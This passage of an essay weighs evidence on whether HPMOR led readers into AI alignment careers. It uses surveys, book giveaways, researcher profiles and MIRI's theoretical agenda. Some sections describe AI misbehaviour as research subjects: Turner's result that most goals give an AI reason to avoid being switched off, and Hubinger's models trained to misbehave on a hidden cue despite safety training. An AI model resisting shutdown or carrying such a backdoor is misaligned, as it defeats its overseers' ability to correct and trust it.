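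If HPMOR's effect resembled that of other written works, these figures make it one influence among many. But people may forget what first led them towards a career, or take it for granted. A student might read HPMOR at seventeen, go to a CFAR workshop at nineteen because of it, meet a mentor there and get a job through the mentor. Asked what mattered most, she might well choose the workshop, the mentor and the job. Those answers would be reasonable, but they would leave out HPMOR, without which she might not have had that career.

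Open Philanthropy also looked at how people had first come across these ideas, where stories are more likely to come up. When sorting the answers, Rose credited HPMOR if someone had read it because a friend mentioned it, loved it and then spent a lot of time on LessWrong. He reasoned that anyone could have recommended HPMOR but no other book could have replaced it. About 36% of first encounters involved a personal contact in some way, including cases like this one.

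A somewhat larger percentage of these respondents had started with LessWrong or HPMOR than in the 2020 EA Survey, an open survey with about ten times as many respondents. HPMOR may make readers unusually serious about their careers, it may have attracted people who were already more capable, or the advisers may have known more people from the rationalist community. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

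The survey's timing probably made HPMOR's influence look smaller than it was. Open Philanthropy was looking mainly for people who had come to its advisers' notice since mid-2017. On average, respondents had first heard of these ideas in 2015, the year HPMOR ended, and Rose thought that most of the effects they reported took place between 2015 and 2018. Someone who discovered the story in 2011 and was already well known by 2016 was less likely to be invited. If most of the people HPMOR drew in found it while Yudkowsky was still writing it, the survey missed many of them.

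Answers also depended on how the staff asked the question. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation, work or meeting place among their four most important factors, then preferred a different one after seeing the list. Open Philanthropy suspected that some people, when prompted with a name, had answered whether they liked it instead of whether it had helped them. This could easily favour a much-loved novel, although people might also forget to mention one until reminded.

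Ten of the 34 items had some connection with the rationalist community. With some exceptions, people disliked these items more often than the rest and more often said they had done harm. Some of the controversial items still had a large positive effect overall, and people rarely reported actual harm from anything on the list.

Those reports almost certainly understate how many people the rationalist community put off. Rose warned that the survey mainly collected success stories, since anyone driven away completely wouldn't have been invited. People who read HPMOR, tried to work on AI and gave up would be missing too. A survey like this could count two people who entered the field because of the story and miss ten others who avoided it because they found the story's fans insufferable.

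### A book that changes nothing

People who came to these communities through HPMOR could be this common in them even if the book had no effect, just as *X-Files* viewers could be more likely to become scientists even if Scully didn't influence them.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 100 are already inclined toward alignment research. They like mathematics, read science fiction and worry about the future of humanity. HPMOR appeals to such people, so 60 of them read it, while only 90 of the other 900 do. A tenth of the inclined teenagers eventually enter the field, whether or not they have read the book, and none of the others do.

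Six of the 150 readers enter the field, or 4%. So do four of the 850 non-readers, or about 0.47%. Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\frac{6/150}{4/850} = 8.5.$$

Readers are therefore 8.5 times as likely as non-readers to become alignment researchers, and 60% of the new researchers have read HPMOR, even though the book made no difference to whether anyone became one. All six of those readers might honestly remember first meeting these ideas in HPMOR, but without it they would have met them somewhere else.

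If the book has an effect, the comparison exaggerates it. Suppose reading HPMOR doubles an inclined teenager's chance of entering the field, from 10% to 20%. Twelve readers then enter instead of six, which makes readers 17 times as likely to enter as non-readers. The six extra people are an impressive result, but far fewer than a ratio of 17 suggests.

Comparing inclined readers with inclined non-readers would remove the selection effect. In the first case, 10% of each group enters the field, so the book's apparent effect vanishes. But this comparison requires knowing who was inclined before they read the book, and a rough measure isn't good enough. A questionnaire might correctly pick out 80% of the inclined teenagers but also pick out 10% of the others by mistake. Among the people it selected, about 8.4% of readers would enter the field, compared with about 2.8% of non-readers, so a book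 with no effect would still appear to triple a person's chances.

None of the surveys measured people's inclinations before they read HPMOR. Thirteen of the 217 respondents to the Open Philanthropy survey mentioned that they had come across two parts of this world separately, such as LessWrong and effective altruism, and only later learned that they were connected. Open Philanthropy hadn't asked about this, so the true number was probably a good deal higher. Without one of those routes, such people might still have arrived, but later.

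### Books for olympiad winners

People who give HPMOR away are trying to reach teenagers like the hundred in the example. The Open Philanthropy survey offers some support for reaching them early. Respondents had typically first heard of these ideas at about 20, and Rose found that, on average, they thought 16 would have been the best age for them to hear of them. But these were people for whom things had gone well, and someone who had heard about the end of the world at 16 and found it unbearable might have answered differently.

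In 2019 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, recommended spending $28,000 on copies of HPMOR for mathematics olympiad medallists. He also considered engineering contests, but thought mathematics olympiads were probably the most valuable place to start. One of his reasons was that medallists who enjoyed the book could then turn to two existing summer programmes for gifted teenagers, SPARC and its European counterpart ESPR, and to a network of people who knew the olympiad world.

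The fund's page lists the grant as not funded, although it became a popular example of wasteful spending by effective altruists and people were still arguing years later about what it had achieved. The grant is evidence of what a grantmaker believed about HPMOR in 2019, but not of the effect of giving away copies.

A much larger giveaway took place in Russia, and people have often confused the two. Mikhail Samin and a group of volunteers crowdfunded a Russian edition and printed about 21,000 copies, each in three hardback volumes. Most of the copies they have distributed went to the campaign's backers. From December 2022 they also sent the book to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry. Samin said that no EA money paid for the printing and that the earlier grant had nothing to do with his group, although its supporters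 had claimed otherwise.

Samin explained in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that the group had contact details for about 1,500 winners who had received HPMOR, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and computer science. He wanted someone to contact them about AI risk, because nobody in the Russian-speaking EA community had time. The only follow-up so far had been an email about the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship programme, to some winners who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows.

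The fund manager had hoped to avoid this difficulty by starting where summer programmes already existed. If HPMOR could recruit people by itself, some of the 1,500 should have found their own way into the field. Samin knew of at least one olympiad gold medallist in computer science who had contacted him and was working through ARENA, a course that teaches the engineering skills needed for alignment research. This is only one case, but it doesn't fit the idea that HPMOR draws people into solitary theory, because ARENA's students build and examine real models.

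The olympiad winners had also asked for the book. Many had seen recommendations from popular scientists and literary critics, and some had already read it. They often requested it along with *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, or *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about controlling AI. If a teenager orders all three and later works on AI safety, any of them might have influenced the decision, or the teenager might have made much the same decision without receiving them.

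Samin was confident that HPMOR mattered most. He said that almost everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety got into it because of the story. He thought it gave readers a few useful intuitions about AI, but that its main effect was to make them care about saving the world and act on it. He wasn't sure how universal this was, because Russian teenagers who like mathematics and computing often like HPMOR's style too.

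Even if Samin's observation about his colleagues is true, it may be weak evidence of the book's influence. He claimed elsewhere to have got 250,000 people to read HPMOR. In a country where the book is that popular among mathematical teenagers, we would expect most of the few who go into AI safety to have read it. It is harder to know whether they went into the field because of it, and Samin was relying on what people had told him.

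The medallists who joined the discussion had the kind of talent the giveaway was meant to find, but they disagreed about its value. One, from the International Mathematical Olympiad, thought science medallists weren't an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the story to possible alignment researchers. Another, who had got into AI safety partly by reading HPMOR ten years earlier, called Samin's plan extremely reasonable.

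Another critic assumed that most recipients would either not read the book or enjoy it without caring about its message, especially since it was free online. Samin's copies did go to people who wanted them, and delivery cost about $5 each. Sending books to all 1,500 winners at that rate would have cost roughly $7,500, not counting printing. That would have been a bargain if it led even one winner to become a good alignment researcher. But if that person had already read HPMOR online, or would have entered the field anyway, the spending would have added nothing to alignment research.

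Another commenter thought that picking out talented people and sending them a novel was a "cult tactic". Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably humanity's most important problem and then decide for themselves whether to work on it. This defence is reasonable if the follow-up is open about its purpose, but it is easier to make for *Human Compatible*, whose cover makes its subject clear, than for a story about wizards in which AI hardly appears.

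The group had about 6,000 copies left and no clear plan for them. It had sent 2,126 to Russian libraries that asked for the book, and a volunteer had offered HPMOR as the prize for a small computer-security puzzle, set for students who reached the national cybersecurity final but didn't win. Someone suggested chess tournaments and medical students. Another commenter recommended the Tournament of Towns, a mathematics competition that clever children in remote places may find easier to enter than the national olympiad. This last idea was perhaps the best of them for finding recruits who wouldn't otherwise hear about AI risk, because many people already compete for the attention of national winners.

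Prizes also offer a way to learn whether the free books worked. A student who just misses a prize is probably much like one who just wins it, but only the winner would normally receive the offer of a book. Researchers could follow students on both sides of the line and estimate the effect of reading HPMOR as

$$\frac{\text{difference in the share who enter the field}}{\text{difference in the share who read the book}}.$$

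Suppose 60% of the narrow winners and 40% of the others read HPMOR, and 3% of the winners and 2% of the others become alignment researchers. The estimated effect of reading the book is the difference in the share who become researchers divided by the difference in the share who read it, which is 0.01/0.20, or 5 percentage points. This estimate applies to students who read the book only because of the offer.

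But winning a prize can also change a career by helping a student get into a better university or win a scholarship. Unless the researchers also studied similar contests whose winners got no books, they would credit HPMOR with those effects too. They would also need about 3,800 people on each side of the prize cutoff to reliably detect a difference between 2% and 3%, which is more than twice as many winners as Samin's group had reached across all subjects.

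## Careers of readers who became alignment researchers

In November 2025 Max Harms, who wrote *Crystal Society*, published an essay on fiction that changed the world. He wrote that several AI researchers have said HPMOR played a central part in their decision to work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and named Mihály Bárász, Alex Turner and Neel Nanda.

Harms published the essay on the day his own new novel about AI came out, so he had a reason to pick striking examples, but he was fairly careful. In a footnote, he doubted that HPMOR had done more than the Sequences to build the rationalist community, and said he saw no obvious skew either way in people's accounts of how they got involved. He also thought that for every person who chose a career because of a story, several others chose theirs for practical reasons or by chance.

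Like medical case reports on single patients, such careers can show that something happens and suggest how, but they can't show how often.

### A proof from a workshop

Bárász's work with MIRI is about as theoretical as alignment research gets. He developed *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and three others at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. They thanked fifteen people by name for comments, along with the readers of LessWrong.

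In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In one version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, neither program seems able to reach a decision before the other does.

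Write $C$ for "FairBot cooperates with its copy" and $\Box C$ for "there is a proof of $C$". FairBot's rule then amounts to

$$C \leftrightarrow \Box C.$$

According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, you can prove $C$ if you can prove $\Box C \rightarrow C$. FairBot's rule supplies $\Box C \rightarrow C$, so a proof of $C$ exists. Both programs find it if they have enough time to search, and both cooperate.

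The link between Bárász and HPMOR depends on Harms's account. Harms doesn't say whether Bárász cared about AI before he read the story, or what the story changed. Anyone who spent a week at a MIRI math workshop would probably have worked on theorems, whether or not they had read HPMOR.

### Turner's years as a theorist

Turner has described his own case in much more detail. *Transcript* is the script of a talk he gave to computer science students at Grinnell College in Iowa, where he had graduated in 2016. He told them that the best advice he could give was to read HPMOR. As a student, he said, he had wanted a fancy car although he didn't like driving, and had taken a Bible he didn't care about to his dorm to seem more wholesome. In 2014 he scrolled past a news item about Elon Musk's fear that AI could cause human extinction, and rolled his eyes.

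He said HPMOR let him see through the eyes of someone trying to do as much good as possible, and made him realise he should care in the same way. He compared it to lab sessions in a computer science course, which win students over by letting them experience the subject. His psychology classes had covered the same mental errors as HPMOR but hadn't made him want to correct his own.

Turner's case looks more like influence than selection. He seems to have lacked the relevant ambitions before he read the story, and he wasn't a regular reader. He was already studying computer science, though, and he recalled having been willing to defy social convention in 2016.

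Turner's talk left out a step between reading HPMOR and working on alignment. He told the students only that in 2018 he had looked up the best arguments on each side and changed his mind about AI. In LessWrong comments written before he started that work, he gave much of the credit to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI. HPMOR had made him want to read the Sequences, which had seemed opaque. He then read several essays on AI risk without feeling that he personally had to do anything. *Superintelligence* made him think about the problem for long enough to feel that he did.

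Turner's talk was meant to recommend HPMOR, so it naturally left out another book. If the talk were his only account, HPMOR would look like a more direct cause than it was. Harms tells a similar story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who was greatly impressed by H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs but treated it purely as fiction. Szilard acted only in 1933, when he wanted to prove Ernest Rutherford wrong for dismissing the idea of harvesting nuclear power.

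In his early comments, Turner said he wanted newcomers to AI safety to meet in small groups for half an hour a week to set goals and compare notes. He had already founded a student group along these lines. He thought people would learn faster in pairs than alone because the two would make different mistakes. He also expected beginners to feel more useful once they saw people who weren't "supergeniuses like Eliezer" doing the work.

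Turner's first research was more solitary. He was by then a doctoral student in Oregon, where the two AI-minded professors he spoke to had dismissed alignment. His account of how he came up with his best-known early idea is much like Harry's breakthrough with the eraser. After coffee with a friend, Turner went to the library, put on an anime soundtrack and stared at a whiteboard until he could write down a new equation.

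The equation was meant to measure how much an AI's actions disturb the world. If people can't specify exactly what they want from an AI, they might at least penalise it for doing anything drastic. Earlier researchers had measured changes in the world itself, whereas Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an AI for gaining or losing the ability to achieve a range of randomly chosen goals.

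In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended giving Turner $30,000 towards a thesis on "Limited Agent Foundations". Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, liked that Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early, and started on open problems before studying everything people said he needed. But Habryka thought that research on measuring impact was very unlikely to solve the central problems of alignment. He recommended the grant only because other researchers he trusted were excited about it.

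The fund recommended $30,000 each for three other people in the same round to do independent conceptual research, and said that MIRI's researchers would assess the quality of their work. Habryka wrote that a substantial number of the community's top people, including some of that round's grantees, had entered through HPMOR, but he didn't say which. The grants made it possible to do theory alone. A theorist can live for months on $30,000, but the same sum pays for very little training of large models. The size of the grants may therefore explain some of the solitary habits that people attribute to fiction.

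From 2019 Turner also tried to prove an old idea about AI, that almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open. He needed a definition of power, and chose one that, in a world without chance, comes to

$$\text{power}(s)=(1-\gamma)\;\underset{R}{\text{average}}\;\Big(\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t)\Big).$$

$s$ is the AI's current situation, and $s_t$ is its situation $t$ steps later if it follows the plan $\pi$. The average is over goals $R$ drawn at random, and for each goal the AI follows whichever plan collects the most reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the total into an average per step.

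Suppose a random goal gives each situation a reward anywhere between 0 and 1. A switched-off AI stays in one situation forever, so its power is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An AI that can pick any of three situations and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. For most goals, then, keeping the choice open is better than being switched off.

Turner's dissertation contained 281 theorems, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave his main paper on power a spotlight in 2021. But in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he wrote that he had stuck to comfortable, clearly bounded problems because he enjoyed proving new theorems, and that he should have stopped much earlier. Another researcher replied that the work on power helped persuade sceptical engineers, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than an informal essay. Turner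 remained unconvinced, and by 2024 he sometimes fantasised about retracting the main paper because he thought it could mislead people about how real systems behave.

Turner also regretted having been too deferential. He had wanted to be more like Yudkowsky, Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, another well-known researcher. When a high-status person wrote something confusing, he assumed he was misreading it. This is surprising because he loved HPMOR, a story about thinking for yourself. The book seems to have made him want to be independent some years before he became so.

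In 2018, Turner saw himself as a character in what he called the "upstart alignment researcher" narrative. Then he hurt his hands and couldn't type, and he felt that he had fallen off the path. He now advises people against living out narratives. Turner doesn't blame HPMOR for this, and he credits Yudkowsky's fiction with part of his recovery. He told Yudkowsky that he had fixed many of his mistakes in the spring of 2022 partly because of a passage in "planecrash" in which Keltham notices whenever he has the same thought two or three times and asks himself why.

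### From theorems to experiments

In his next project, Turner challenged views held in the community where he had learned to be a contrarian. In early 2022 he and a fellow researcher, Quintin Pope, decided that the classic arguments for expecting AI to be dangerous had glaring problems. Those arguments usually start with the question of what an AI's goal will be. Turner and Pope proposed that trained systems, like people, have many smaller goals, which they called shards, and that different situations activate different shards.

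At the end of 2022, Turner switched from theory to experiments because AI was moving fast and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was also tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, had convinced him that arguing online achieved little. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him to do something other people didn't know how to do, because then they would ask how he had done it.

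Within weeks he had a result from a small neural network trained to guide a mouse through a maze to some cheese. He took the difference between the network's internal activity with the cheese in the maze and without it. When he subtracted this difference from the network's activity as it ran, the mouse often ignored the cheese. He and a team of junior researchers then steered a language model in a similar way. Adding the difference between its internal responses to "Love" and "Hate" made its writing more positive. Dozens of papers by other researchers followed.

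Turner's first period as a theorist lasted a little under five years and ended partly because he felt a sense of urgency. In *Alex Turner*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, he wrote that humanity was on a "hinge of history" and still had time to get AI right. The research he listed there was mostly experimental.

Turner joined Google DeepMind and, by his own account, left in June 2026. According to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, his reasons were similar to those of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the race to superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026) that Turner had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including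 autonomous weapons.

Like Harry, Turner treated the outcome as his problem, even though his job was in research and other people were in charge of contracts. But he worked through his colleagues. In a discussion of the military deal, he said he was responsible for about half of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind staff on a joint document, including all the senior ones.

He still mentors junior researchers through MATS, a training programme for people entering the field, and says that he eats lunch and lifts weights with them. He is still open to theoretical work, and MATS's *Team Shard* lists putting shard theory on a firmer mathematical footing as a possible project, alongside others that involve training and testing models.

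### Nanda's interpretability team

Neel Nanda fits the picture of the solitary theorist even less well, although he competed for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad and took the hardest pure mathematics courses he could at Cambridge. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, he said that he got into effective altruism through a university society and, when he was much younger, through reading things like LessWrong and HPMOR. He said that HPMOR "holds a very special place in my heart".

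Nanda didn't say that HPMOR decided his career. He had been planning to go into finance, and near the end of his degree he was burning out on work that seemed abstract and useless. He thought that AI might be extremely important and that he was good at technical things, so he gave himself a year to find out whether he could help. He spent it on internships at several laboratories but didn't take to any of the projects. Then he got a job at Anthropic with Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internals to work out what algorithms it has learned.

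He also told the interviewer that he likes a stable path that other people respect, and that having friends in AI safety made the choice much easier for the conformist in him. He saw the danger in this, since it is hard to tell whether an idea is nonsense when everyone around you believes it. He thought that enjoying interpretability and repeatedly seeing signs that he was good at it mattered most in the end.

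His best-known early project shows how a mathematician can be at home in experimental work. He studied a small network trained to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock, so that 11 + 5 = 4. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. Nanda found that the network had learned to treat each number as a rotation. Eleven is 11/12 of a full turn and five is 5/12, which makes

$$\frac{11}{12}+\frac{5}{12}=1+\frac{4}{12},$$

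or one complete turn and 4/12 of another, and so the answer is 4. He needed trigonometry to recognise the method, but he had to take a trained network apart to discover that it was there. He did this while living on grants as an independent researcher. For a time, then, he was fairly solitary and thoroughly empirical.

By 2025 Nanda was running Google DeepMind's interpretability team at age 26. He told 80,000 Hours that he had fallen into the job when the previous leader stepped down. He had mentored about 50 people in four years. Unlike many researchers, he enjoys supervising, and he thinks he can achieve more by making ten or twenty other people better at research. He has also built a free software library for interpretability and posts videos of himself doing research so that others can learn how.

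Only one of the lessons Nanda drew, "you can just do things", is one Yudkowsky might have written. Nanda recommends saying yes to frightening opportunities as long as little can go wrong, which is close to the advice in *Hero Licensing*. He has acted on that lesson by running a team and answering emails from strangers. He has also grown less attached to elegant methods. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a big convert to probes, which are simple detectors that researchers train on a model's internal activity. He described them as really boring but effective.

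In 2026, Nanda and four co-authors, including his colleague Arthur Conmy, published a paper about steering vectors, the technique Turner had made popular three years earlier.

### Joseph and Harms

Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2023). She was ambitious and felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts. She said the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders." She looked for more of Yudkowsky's writing, found his arguments about AI, and from there moved towards effective altruism.

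Her description sounds like selection, since she felt like an outsider before she read HPMOR. But the book also gave her a reason to look up its author, whom a 14-year-old in Massachusetts probably wouldn't have come across so soon otherwise. She became an AI researcher who studies the internals of vision models, and later a public critic of the community she had joined. Her research is closer to Nanda's than to anything MIRI was doing when she first read the book.

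Harms himself is a theorist who came to the field by stumbling on Yudkowsky's technical work, not through HPMOR. He now does research at MIRI, where he has written about how to design an AI that lets people correct it. He gives fiction some credit, since he grew up on *Dune* and became a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. But he also wonders whether some inborn disposition drew him to both, in which case *Dune* didn't make him a transhumanist.

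One reader replied to his essay that the *Crystal* novels were the main reason they had begun to worry about AI. The novels had helped them see that a mind could be qualitatively better than ours as well as faster, and the reader went on to read Bostrom. Turner had also read Bostrom after reading a novel about wizards.

Some sceptics think that such readers have mistaken a plot for evidence. *Noosphere89's Shortform* traces much of the worry about AI doom to HPMOR and *Friendship Is Optimal*, a *My Little Pony* fan fiction about a superintelligent AI. The complaint might apply to *Friendship Is Optimal* or the *Crystal* novels, which do depict AI, but it fits HPMOR's recruits less well. Turner took a motive and some habits of thought from the story, but his beliefs about AI, some of which he later rejected, came from nonfiction.

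### People who took other routes

Several theorists couldn't have come to the subject through HPMOR because they were already working on it when the story began. Two of the people whom Bárász and his co-authors thanked, Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, had published ideas about how rational agents should decide before Yudkowsky posted the first chapter in 2010. Scott Aaronson, a theorist in another field, came much later and for different reasons, including progress in machine learning. He went to OpenAI in 2022 and devised a hidden statistical watermark for AI-written text.

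Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is a less certain example. He spent years on agent foundations before he and Yudkowsky wrote their book calling for a halt. When Max Raskin asked him in *Interview with Nate Soares* whether he was a fan of science fiction, Soares said it wasn't a big part of his personality, but that *Ender's Game* had affected him as a child. HPMOR is fantasy, so his answer leaves open whether he also liked Harry.

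*Ender's Game* is about a brilliant boy whom adults manipulate into saving humanity. A reader of Harms's essay complained that the novel persuades people they are super-geniuses who can change the course of history single-handedly. If stories about gifted children do push readers towards solitary theory, comparing people who have read HPMOR with people who haven't will understate the effect, because many in the second group grew up on *Ender's Game*.

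Some experimenters feel just as much urgency. Evan Hubinger leads research on alignment at Anthropic. Novara Media reported that in September 2026 he endorsed Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Like Turner, he began with theory. In 2019 he and four co-authors wrote a largely conceptual paper on how training could produce an AI with goals of its own. Five years later he led a large team that trained language models to misbehave when given a particular cue, and found that standard safety training often failed to stop the misbehavior.

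| Person | Route in | First agenda | Later agenda | Solitary or team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bárász | HPMOR, according to Harms | Proofs about cooperating programs (2013) | Not known | Team of six |
| Turner | HPMOR, the Sequences, *Superintelligence* | Measures of impact and power (2018) | Steering and training language models | Often alone, then teams |
| Nanda | LessWrong, HPMOR, a university EA society | Interpretability (about 2021) | Interpretability | Mostly teams |
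| Joseph | HPMOR at 14, then Yudkowsky's other writing | Interpretability of image models | Not known | Teams |
| Harms | Yudkowsky's technical work | Theory at MIRI | Theory at MIRI | Not known |
| Soares | Not known; liked *Ender's Game* | Agent foundations | Campaign for a halt | Small team |
| Hubinger | Not known | Theory of learned goals (2019) | Experiments at Anthropic | Teams |
| Aaronson | Progress in machine learning, papers on AI risk | Watermarks for AI text (2022) | Not known | Not known |

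### How much the cases can show

When someone entered the field predicts their first agenda at least as well as what they had read. Bárász went to a MIRI workshop in 2013, when there was little else for an alignment researcher to join. Turner started in 2018 with MIRI's reading list. Nanda arrived when Anthropic was hiring people to examine language models. Turner and Hubinger both moved from theory to experiments as the models improved.

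It is worth working out how little Harms's three names can tell us about a preference for theory. Suppose that half of all new alignment researchers start with theory, and that reading HPMOR raises the share to 80%. Bárász and Turner started with theory and Nanda with experiments. Compared with a world where the story has no effect, this result is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.8\times0.2}{0.5\times0.5\times0.5}\approx1.02$$

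times as likely, so it is almost no evidence either way. Their later careers count a little against a lasting effect. Turner and Nanda both ended up in experimental work, which would be about six times as likely if the story had no effect as it would if 80% of its readers stayed theorists.

Harms presumably chose people his readers would have heard of, rather than picking names at random. Podcast hosts ask researchers who lead teams at Google DeepMind how they got started. Someone who read HPMOR at nineteen, worked alone on a theory of rational agents for three years and then ran out of money would be a perfect example of the solitary theorist, but would be very unlikely to appear on anyone's list. The sample therefore probably makes HPMOR's readers look more successful, more sociable and more inclined to empirical work than they were.

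People also leave out some of their influences. Turner's talk omitted *Superintelligence*, and the MIT students in Scott Alexander's anecdote omitted the fan fiction. One commenter on Harms's essay thought leaving out fiction was more common, because serious people don't like to admit that a novel changed their lives. Among researchers who are proud of having read HPMOR, leaving out nonfiction may well be more common.

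Readers who left alignment research, or set out to enter it but never did, are the hardest to find. Harms gives an example from another field. His brother-in-law grew up watching the spy series *Alias* and set out in high school to become a federal agent, but went into technology because the good jobs were there. Harms is sure the series influenced him, but a study of federal agents' careers would not include him.

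## Which alignment problems got worked on

Readers of HPMOR who went into alignment research mostly worked on the problems that were available when they arrived. If the story changed the field's priorities, it must have affected which problems were available or how long people kept working on them. MIRI is the best place to look for this effect, since it had the closest ties to the story and did the most theoretical work.

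### The agenda of 2014

MIRI published a technical research agenda in December 2014. Six supporting papers covered the main problems in more detail, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained what they thought people should understand before building an AI smarter than humans. They wanted to know how to design an AI that reliably pursues its goals, how to give it good goals, and how to make sure it lets its programmers correct their mistakes.

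Soares and Fallenstein used four tests to choose problems. Each problem had to be one that people could make progress on immediately and that few others were already working on. Solving it had to help with safe AI in particular, more than with AI in general, and it had to be something people couldn't safely leave to later AI systems. They considered program verification, the use of proofs to check that software does what it should, absolutely crucial for reliable software, but left it out mainly because plenty of researchers were already studying it.

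The group deliberately set a contrarian agenda, treating a problem's popularity as a reason not to work on it. That is a sensible way for a very small group to choose its work, and it can be explained without the influence of a novel.

### Betting on unproved theorems

One of the problems was how to be reasonably unsure about mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and already know all the consequences of its axioms.

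*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes treating probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 20% must buy or sell the share at 20 cents with anyone who wants to trade. Meanwhile, a theorem prover settles more sentences each day.

The traders are computer programs that bet against the reasoner. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

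Suppose that on day $n$ the reasoner charges 20 cents for a share in the claim that digit number $10^n$ of π is a 7. These digits soon get so far along that no fast program is likely to predict them. But a trader can notice that about one in ten turns out to be a 7, and sell a share each time. On average it gains

$$20 - 0.1\times 100 = 10$$

cents a share, so a thousand sales bring in about $100, and the profits have no upper limit. The trader can control its risk by waiting for the prover to settle old bets before making many new ones. A logical inductor can't let this continue, so its price has to approach 10 cents. If a fast method of calculating the digits did exist, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to approach either nothing or $1.

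Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that logical inductors exist and showed how to build one. Their algorithm keeps a growing list of possible traders, each with a limited budget, and sets each day's prices so that those traders together can gain almost nothing.

A logical inductor can also learn to believe theorems before it has proofs. Suppose a program prints a hard-to-prove theorem every day. If the inductor kept pricing these theorems too low, a trader could profit by buying them all and waiting for the proofs, so the inductor has to learn to trust the program. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

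A logical inductor also handles sentences like G, which is true only if the AI gives it a probability below one half. Over time, the probability it assigns to such sentences settles at one half.

None of this produced a practical AI. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm wastes resources and has no way to direct its computation toward particular questions, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run. You would expect this kind of result from people who thought the main difficulty was that nobody understood the problem.

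### Trusting a successor

Soares and Fallenstein thought that people might build a less capable AI that designed its own successors, rather than build a superintelligent one directly. The outcome would then depend on how well that AI judged its successors. It couldn't work out in advance everything a smarter successor would do, so it would have to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

Suppose both AIs act only on what they can prove, and use the same rules of logic. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$". To trust its successor completely, the original AI would need to prove

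$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every sentence $\varphi$. By Löb's theorem, however, an AI that could do this could also prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. The theorem that lets two copies of FairBot cooperate also prevents a consistent AI from proving that a copy of itself reasons correctly. It could still trust a successor that used weaker logic, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

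Logical induction partly gets around this by replacing proof with high confidence. If an AI learned that it would later be more than 90% sure that a program was safe, it should presumably be at least 90% sure now. But this rule fails for some sentences about the AI's own future beliefs. Let H be the sentence "this AI will later give H a probability below 90%". If the AI learns that it will later give H a probability above 90%, it knows that H is false.

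The solution is to let the AI see its later probabilities only approximately. Let $w$ be a weight that is 0 if the later probability of $\varphi$ is at most $p$, rises steadily just above $p$, and soon reaches 1. Let $T$ be 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false. In the long run, a logical inductor's present expectations satisfy

$$E(T\,w) \;\gtrsim\; p\,E(w),$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing". Suppose the AI thinks there is a 40% chance that it will later be well over 90% sure that the program is safe, and a 60% chance that it will be well under. It must then give a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, to becoming sure and being right.

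The mathematicians at MIRI's 2012 workshop had dealt with G in a similar way. But getting an AI to trust its own later beliefs doesn't solve the whole problem, because a successor might have a different design or different goals.

The agenda's work on decision theory also dealt with copies. Suppose you play the prisoner's dilemma against a program that makes the same choice as you 98% of the time. You each get 2 points if you both cooperate and 1 if you both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 3 and the victim nothing. If you treat your own choice as evidence of the program's, you expect 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points from cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 from betraying. But if you treat the program's choice as fixed, because you can't physically affect it, betraying gains you a point whatever the program does.

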